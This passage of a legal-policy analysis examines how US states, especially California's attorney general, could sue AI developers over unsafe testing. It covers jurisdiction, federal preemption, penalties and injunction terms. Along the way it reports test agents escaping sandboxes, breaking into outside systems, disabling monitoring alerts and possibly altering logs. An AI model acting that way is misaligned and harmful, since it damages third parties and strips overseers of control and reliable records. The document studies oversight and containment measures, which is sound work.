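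California would have more trouble establishing jurisdiction over Larkfield for an unsafe test of a model that the company has never released. If an agent escaped and broke into a company in Fresno, the damage in California would not be enough by itself. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that the defendant must itself have created a connection with the state, beyond harming a resident. Larkfield could say that it aimed nothing at California, since it didn't know that the agent had left the sandbox. The state could reply that Larkfield built the agent, told it to attack computers and is responsible for where it went. Courts have not settled how this rule applies to autonomous software. If no agent had escaped, California would have very little basis for jurisdiction.

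California also has to show that its statute applies to the conduct. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state supreme court held that the UCL did not cover unpaid overtime that residents of other states had worked outside California, even though Oracle had decided in California how to pay them. OpenAI could cite the case if the July test ran on computers in another state. Bonta would answer that the important failure was in monitoring, so he should find out where the people who designed and supervised the test were working.

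The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and judges infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Companies used to argue that a state law was invalid if it controlled what they did in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from elsewhere. A state would be in a similar position if it required a safety test before a model went on sale to its residents, but not if it tried to control internal experiments in Ohio by a company with no customers in the regulating state.

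### What the White House and Congress can displace

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy (Broadband Breakfast, *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026). The department's memo lists grounds for suing, including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

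The order cannot displace a state law by itself. Congress passed statutes to displace state rules on airline fares and most state rules on new-car emissions. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts these statutes with the order, which can affect a developer's duties only through further steps such as a successful lawsuit. No federal statute specifies how developers must test frontier models, so a state testing law has little to conflict with.

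The department has mostly supported lawsuits that xAI started. In April 2026, it joined xAI's case against Colorado. In August, it filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerns safety testing or a general consumer protection statute. As of early December, the department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53.

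The Justice Department might try to stop an attorney general's lawsuit instead of a statute, as it did in Hawaii over climate change. On 30 April 2025, it asked a federal court to prevent the state from suing oil companies. Hawaii sued them in state court the next day. The federal government argued that Hawaii's case would raise energy costs nationwide and interfere with federal regulation and foreign policy, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the federal case for good because the government lacked standing, having failed on injury, causation and remedy. Hunt had lost in the same court on injury and remedy. Other judges need not follow the ruling, but if the department tried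 to block the suit against OpenAI, the ruling would help California.

Congress could restrict state enforcement much further. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general opposed the plan, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 in July. The House text would have blocked a law like SB 53, but it exempted general laws that treat AI like other systems with comparable functions, so much of the UCL would have remained enforceable.

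In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that again asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws while leaving states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. Some proposals go the other way. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to deny federal funds for carrying out the December order, and 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September to regulate AI development itself, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. A federal testing law could help or hurt the states, depending on whether it let them enforce it, as the Consumer Product Safety Act partly does.

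### xAI's suits against California and Colorado

At the end of 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block AB 2013, the state's law on training data. It argued that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. SB 53 could be vulnerable to the same arguments because it also requires developers to publish documents.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013 while the case continues. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a company's model. A state has more freedom to require factual statements of this kind than to make people express opinions. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* emphasizes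 that he decided only that xAI was not entitled to emergency relief.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed skeptical of its case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

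SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj points out. It may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it requires a summary of catastrophic risks, which involves judgment, rather than AB 2013's factual list of data sources. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked a California law that made online companies assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. That law required companies to give opinions about lawful speech. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it looks more like an ordinary safety law, but a developer challenging it would certainly cite the case.

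The Colorado suit began in April 2026. The state's 2024 AI act would have required developers to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring. xAI claimed that it would have to retrain its chatbot Grok to express the state's views on fairness, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The company also objected that the act covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was built. The Justice Department added a claim that the act itself authorized discrimination.

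No judge has decided these questions. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement and then replaced the act, which EPIC thinks may leave xAI with nothing to challenge. But according to McDermott, xAI has kept the option of asking for an injunction after the state adopts rules under the replacement. The case is still a warning to states, because xAI had enough money to sue early and stopped Colorado from enforcing a law without having to prove it unconstitutional.

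### Which laws are most exposed

| Federal limit | Position in December 2026 | SB 53 and other AI statutes | The UCL, nuisance and other general laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | The Justice Department has backed two challenges by xAI | Main target, but only a court can block them | Little direct effect |
| Preemption by Congress | Proposed but apparently not enacted | Could become unenforceable | Would probably survive in part, depending on the wording |
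| Compelled speech | On appeal in xAI's California case | Threatens published frameworks and reports | Little effect, since false advertising has no protection |
| Trade secrets | On appeal in the same case | Limited threat, since SB 53 allows redaction | Mainly affects how a state handles evidence |
| Limits on regulating other states | Raised against Colorado but not decided | A threat if a law covers tests with no link to the state | The same threat |

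Bonta's case rests on the UCL and nuisance law, so even if Congress displaced SB 53 next year, he could still argue that OpenAI deceived the public and ran its tests dangerously. His case would be more vulnerable if a new federal law also barred states from using general statutes to regulate how companies develop AI. OpenAI would then say that an order about its sandboxes did that. The claim about misleading statements would be the most likely to survive, because it would require OpenAI only to tell the truth about its tests.

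General laws also depend on AI statutes more than the table shows. If a court struck down SB 53's publishing duties, developers could withdraw their frameworks or make them vaguer. Prosecutors could still sue over false statements about testing, but they would have fewer statements to check.

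## Choosing a remedy and deciding whether to act now

A state that overcomes the objections about notice, standing and federal law must still ask the judge for a specific remedy. If a risky test has injured nobody, there is no loss to repay, so the most useful remedy is usually an order that makes the next test safer. Penalties and other payments matter mainly because they change what companies do.

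### Stopping a test before trial

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a California judge can grant within a day or two. If the company has had no notice, the order normally lasts only until a hearing about two weeks later. The state has to show that serious harm could occur before that hearing, so it needs evidence about a particular test, such as an engineer's statement that agents with hacking tools are running on an open connection.

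At the hearing, the judge can grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. A private plaintiff usually has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court made these injunctions easier to get for governments enforcing a law that authorizes injunctions, as the UCL does. If the government will probably win at trial, the judge presumes that the danger to the public outweighs the burden on the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs that harm against the danger to the public. An order to put someone on duty overnight would hardly do such harm, but an order to stop training a flagship model for a year might.

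In 2020, California and three cities won a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft, which they accused of wrongly treating drivers as independent contractors. The injunction was put on hold during the appeal. An appeals court upheld it that October, but voters changed the law less than two weeks later.

The wording of an order can affect whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something new, but not an order to refrain from doing something. So a state would do better to seek an order forbidding cyberattack tests without live monitoring than one requiring a monitoring system to be built. This doesn't always work, because judges also consider an order's practical effect.

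After a trial, the judge can make an injunction permanent. The state must have a reason to expect the practice to continue or return, even though it doesn't have to show that anyone has been harmed.

If the state proves a public nuisance, it can also ask for abatement, an order to remove the danger. The judge could order the developer to close the hole in its sandbox, warn the owners of systems that its agents entered, and help remove any software the agents left there. When nobody has suffered an injury, the state needs strong evidence of the threat.

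### Money when nobody has lost any

Restitution returns money or property that a company obtained through unfair competition. If customers paid for ChatGPT because of false assurances about testing, a court could order refunds even if no agent had accessed their computers. But nobody had paid for the unreleased model in the July test. Hugging Face couldn't use restitution to recover its repair costs either, because OpenAI never received that money.

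Disgorgement takes away a company's gain, so it doesn't depend on a customer's loss. California's *Government Code section 12527.6* lets a court award it when the attorney general sues under the UCL or the state's False Advertising Law. The court must consider any penalties and restitution when deciding whether to award disgorgement and how much. The section was still in force on 1 January 2026, when FindLaw last updated its copy of the *California Code, Government Code*.

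Bonta sponsored the bill that created this power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Unfair competition and false advertising* (2023) explained that some companies had gone bankrupt before repaying the people they cheated, and others had kept profits that judgments did not fully recover. The money therefore goes into a fund, which the legislature can let the attorney general use to pay victims in his other cases.

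The section doesn't define "gain," so a judge would have to decide whether the term includes the $3 million a year that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, saved by not using better containment.

The state can obtain a civil penalty without showing that anyone was harmed or that the defendant profited. Once the state proves violations of the UCL, the court must impose a penalty for each one, although it can choose a small amount.

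### How the count changes the penalty

If a judge treated each of OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control as a violation by both named defendants and imposed the UCL's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If each loss of control were instead one violation of SB 53, penalized at that law's $1 million cap, the total would be $80 million. These totals are only illustrative, because a loss of control does not automatically violate either law and California does not appear to be seeking SB 53 penalties.

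The UCL doesn't define what counts as one violation, so judges decide what to count in each case. Their choice can affect the total penalty more than the rate per violation does, as the table shows. The last two rows use invented numbers.

| What the judge counts as one violation | Number | Maximum under the UCL for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
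| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action by the agents that Hugging Face counted | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each copy of a misleading safety document sent to a business | 50,000 | $250 million |
| Each user who read a misleading statement | 20 million | $100 billion |

A California appeals court considered how to count misleading statements in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold pelvic mesh, an implant for prolapse and incontinence. The trial judge found that for 17 years Ethicon's instructions and marketing had concealed serious long-term risks, including chronic pain. The judge counted each misleading communication separately and found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $343,993,750.

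Ethicon argued that the judge should have counted days, or used the rate at which patients needed another operation. In a brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed counting the consumers the company addressed. The appeals court accepted the judge's method because Ethicon had aimed its material at doctors and likely patients.

The court contrasted this with *Olson*, a 1979 case about a real estate agent's misleading newspaper advertisements. Prosecutors in that case wanted to count every copy of the newspaper as a violation, which could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute for a single newspaper. The *Olson* court refused and instead counted each publication as at least one violation, plus another for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it.

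A system card on a public website is more like the newspaper advertisement, so a state would need evidence of how many people read the misleading passage. A safety summary that salespeople emailed to 500 banks is more like Ethicon's brochures. The Chamber's method would reduce the total when a company sends one doctor ten brochures, but could greatly increase it for a web page with millions of readers.

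The appeals court removed about $42 million of Ethicon's penalty because the state had not proved what sales representatives told doctors in person. The state's accountant admitted he did not know whether mesh came up at company-sponsored meals. California faces a similar problem with OpenAI. The state has a total of more than 80 incidents, but it would have to prove what happened in each one to collect a penalty for it.

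The remaining $302,037,500 was less than half of 1 percent of Johnson & Johnson's net worth. The court considered the company's culpability, the harm, the penalties under similar laws and its ability to pay, and held that the penalty was not an excessive fine. An AI developer whose test injured nobody would have a better argument about harm. It might also face fewer violations. Ethicon owed penalties under two statutes for much of the same material, and the caption of the complaint against OpenAI does not cite one of them, the False Advertising Law.

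The $400,000 penalty at the low end of the table would hardly affect a large developer. It is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. The injunction is likely to matter more unless the state can prove many thousands of violations.

### An order that a court can check

If the judge ordered OpenAI only to test and develop its models safely, the order would be too vague to enforce, like the FTC's order against LabMD. OpenAI's own promises of more isolated test environments and quicker intervention are not much more precise, because a judge could not tell how much isolation or speed would be enough.

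The table below turns the same aims into checkable terms. These terms would apply to every test in which an agent has tools for breaking into computers. The time limits are examples, and engineers for both sides should help the judge set the real ones.

| Subject | Vague term | Testable term | How a court would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Use a secure environment | Block all traffic out of the sandbox, except to addresses on a list written before the test | Network records show traffic to another address |
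| Monitoring | Monitor agents adequately | Keep a trained person on duty throughout the test to answer every serious alert within 15 minutes | The duty roster has a gap, or an answer came too late |
| Stop rule | Intervene promptly | If an agent escapes or disables an alert, stop every run in that sandbox within 30 minutes; restart only after a named executive signs a report on the cause and repair | Computer records show a run after the deadline or before the signature |
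| Reporting | Be transparent | Tell the attorney general about each stop within 72 hours, and report the total number of tests every month | An outside checker finds a stop that the company did not report |
| Independent check | Consult outside experts | Have a security firm that both sides accept try to break out of the sandbox before the first test and every three months; it reports to the court and the company on the same day | The report is late or describes a hole that the company left open |

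Most breaches would show up only in the company's records, so the order must also protect those records. An agent that can disable monitoring, as some of OpenAI's could, might be able to alter logs too. The company should immediately copy its logs to a computer that neither the agents nor the testing staff can change.

The reporting term would require OpenAI to keep a promise it has already made. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI can abandon this voluntary framework at any time, but it would need the judge's permission to stop reporting if a court order required it.

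A company could still follow all these terms and run an unsafe test. The person on duty might not understand the alerts, or an agent might escape through an address on the approved list. The security firm's attempts to break out help because they test the sandbox itself rather than the paperwork. The terms will also become outdated as models improve. California judges can change an injunction when the facts change materially, and the order could set a review date.

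The penalty for disobeying a UCL injunction is also small. An intentional violation costs up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer that ran unmonitored tests every day for a year could owe about $2.2 million. A judge can also hold the company in contempt, which would be embarrassing but might not cost it much more.

### Settling with an outside monitor

In a settlement, a company can agree to terms that a judge might not impose, including much larger payments for each breach. It could also promise not to release a model until it has finished any evaluation that the order delayed, a commitment that the letter from fifteen attorneys general did not ask for. The state needs no proof of injury, but it needs enough evidence to make the company prefer a settlement to a trial. By settling, the state also gives up the chance of a ruling that would clarify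 the law for other developers.

*Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) explains that in most states the attorney general can accept a formal promise, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, without filing a lawsuit. In some states the assurance has the force of a court-approved settlement once the parties sign it, while in others a judge has to approve it. An office should make sure the agreement is enforceable before dropping its investigation.

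An outside monitor can check whether the company keeps its promises, but hiring one does not guarantee that violations will be caught. A 2012 settlement order with the FTC required Facebook to have outsiders assess its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged the program effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

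Facebook hired and paid PwC. An AI developer would probably have to pay its monitor too, but the state should have an equal say in choosing it. The monitor should be able to read the logs directly and visit without warning, so it does not have to rely on the developer's description of its tests.

### The case for acting before harm

All these remedies cost time and money. The alternative is to let a company decide how to run its tests and make it pay if it hurts someone. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared this approach with safety regulation. He concluded that the choice depends on:

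- whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit after causing harm;
- how much each approach costs to administer.

A developer usually knows more than a state about its models and the cost of containing them, which favors leaving the choice to the developer. But this advantage is smaller when the developer doesn't monitor its own tests. OpenAI, for example, says it learned of the July escape from the victim.

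The company's limited ability to pay is a stronger reason to act early. Suppose Larkfield has $2 billion in assets and each year runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss to the public is $50 million a year. Larkfield can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 million a year on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the public would gain five times as much.

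Larkfield would have even less reason to spend the money if it might never face a lawsuit. If victims could trace the attack to Larkfield only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $1 million. An attack by an AI agent may be hard to trace, especially if the agent uses stolen passwords or deletes records.

Waiting until harm occurs costs less to administer, because courts hear liability cases only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

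On these criteria, a small break-in with a known culprit may not need early action, because the victim can sue and the developer can pay. The argument for acting early is much stronger when a test could cause a disaster that the developer couldn't pay for.

A state can combine safety regulation with liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that using both is generally better, because regulators make mistakes when they lack information, and liability deters too little when companies can escape lawsuits or can't pay. A developer that obeys a court's order on AI testing should therefore still have to compensate anyone it injures through a danger the order overlooked.

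Shavell compared liability with rules that apply to a whole activity. A suit by an attorney general falls between the two, because a judge examines one company's past conduct but can act before a disaster. The judge can fit an order to that company's sandbox, but may know even less about AI than a specialized regulator would.

That lack of knowledge can be expensive. If one in every 10,000 of Larkfield's tests leads to a breakout, the $3 million containment prevents only $0.9 million in losses a year. A judge who thought breakouts were ten times as common would reasonably order it, and the order would waste about $2 million a year. An order can also delay useful work. A model that finds unknown software flaws could help hospitals fix them before criminals use them, and a six-month halt would delay those fixes. These are good reasons to order a specific precaution instead of a general halt,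 because a company could resume testing as soon as it complied.

### Evidence on what enforcement does

There is good information about what state enforcers do, but much less about whether it works. Cox and colleagues studied every case that states and two federal agencies resolved in 2014 under a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. They found 798 cases, including 671 that a state had brought on its own. The enforcers won 31 of the 32 that ended in a contested decision.

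This success rate may not apply to a case against a frontier developer. Just over half of the 671 cases were against individuals or very small businesses, typically with less than $592,000 in annual revenue. In 104 cases, the state won by default. Only 47 cases involved a company in the study's largest category, which began at about 400 employees or $166 million in revenue.

The study covers only one year and leaves out investigations that ended without a case or settlement, as well as the local prosecutors who are active in California. Cox and colleagues set out to describe enforcement, so their results can't show whether companies behaved better afterwards.

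Workplace inspections offer better evidence of prevention. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers for inspection at random. In a study published in *Science* in 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections were associated with a 9.4 percent drop in injury rates and a 26 percent drop in the cost of injuries. Because the agency chose employers at random, the inspections probably caused these drops. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales.

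Publicity can also deter violations. In a 2020 study, Matthew Johnson examined press releases from the federal workplace safety agency about employers that had broken its rules. A single press release led to as much improvement among other employers as 210 additional inspections would have.

These results show that early enforcement can prevent harm, but a state can't use them to estimate how much safer an order would make AI testing. Workplace inspectors apply detailed rules to thousands of employers, and injuries are common enough to count, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and the worst accidents should be very rare. Recalls and data-security orders are harder to study than random inspections because regulators usually act after they have found a problem. A company that improves after such an order might have improved anyway.

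### How early action could backfire

*Companies might test less.* A penalty for each escape gives a company a reason to run fewer tests. If one in 100 of Larkfield's tests ends in an escape, running 100 tests a year instead of 500 would cut expected escapes from five to one. At $2,500 per escape, Larkfield would save only $10,000. At SB 53's cap, it would save $4 million, enough to affect its decision. This may be the most serious risk, because an untested model could do more damage after release than in a leaky sandbox. The best protection is to require the company to complete its evaluations before a release, so that it can't gain by skipping them. A settlement can impose this requirement where no statute does.

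*Companies might disclose less.* California's use of OpenAI's own incident count gives other developers a reason not to disclose incidents. US aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run program can generally avoid a fine or suspension. An attorney general could similarly promise not to seek penalties for escapes that a company reports within a few days. The promise should still allow injunctions and exclude companies that ignored earlier warnings. Otherwise a developer could keep running the same dangerous test as long as it reported each escape.

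*Elected officials might choose targets for publicity.* Voters elect most attorneys general, and a suit against OpenAI attracts more attention than one against a local roofer. The Institute for Legal Reform objects to cases that states bring at the urging of private lawyers who receive a share of the proceeds. Cox and colleagues found outside lawyers in only ten of the states' 671 cases, based on the documents they could examine. The Institute also complains that attorneys general spend settlement money on unrelated projects, though it concedes that such cases are "the exception, not the rule".

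The same article describes research by Colin Provost, who found that multistate suits respond to voters' wishes and work well against severe violations. Responding to voters isn't necessarily bad, but it could lead a state to sue the most famous laboratory instead of the most dangerous one. To answer OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out, Bonta could ask its competitors for the same testing records and explain how he chooses cases. California requires disgorged profits to go to victims, which limits what an attorney general can do with that money.

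*Small offices might be outmatched.* The California Department of Justice lists eight lawyers besides Bonta on its complaint, more than many states could spare for one case. Small states can join a coalition. In the data from Cox and colleagues, companies sued by a single state had a median annual revenue of $460,000, compared with about $3 billion in the seven cases that at least 42 states brought together. All seven cases settled. But a coalition can be slow and may accept weak terms to keep all its members. A small office acting alone could still bring a narrow deception case if it had one clearly false statement and the log that disproved it.

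### Acting now, settling or waiting

If a company is still running tests in a sandbox with a known hole, the state should usually go to court at once, even if it has incomplete evidence about past tests. Every further test adds to the risk, and the state can ask for a narrow order requiring the company to close the hole while the rest of the case continues.

If the company has stopped the tests and will hand over its logs, a settlement is often better because the state can get precise terms and an outside monitor within months. The state should be more reluctant to settle if the company offers only a promise to improve, or if other developers need a court to decide whether the practice is legal.

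Waiting makes sense when the state has little more than a rumor or a general forecast. It can still issue a subpoena, demand that the company preserve its records, and ask for a tolling agreement, which keeps the deadline for suing from passing during the investigation. California's attorney general made such an agreement with Ethicon in October 2012, but the appeals court didn't decide the case, *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, until 2022. According to the trial judge, Ethicon's instructions still left out some risks after the company revised them. A state that waits should set a date by which it will sue if the company has not fixed the problem.

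If OpenAI's agents can still disable monitoring, California Attorney General Rob Bonta has good reason to ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. If OpenAI can prove that it has fixed the problem, a settlement that lets an outsider keep checking would probably protect the public better than a $400,000 penalty several years from now.
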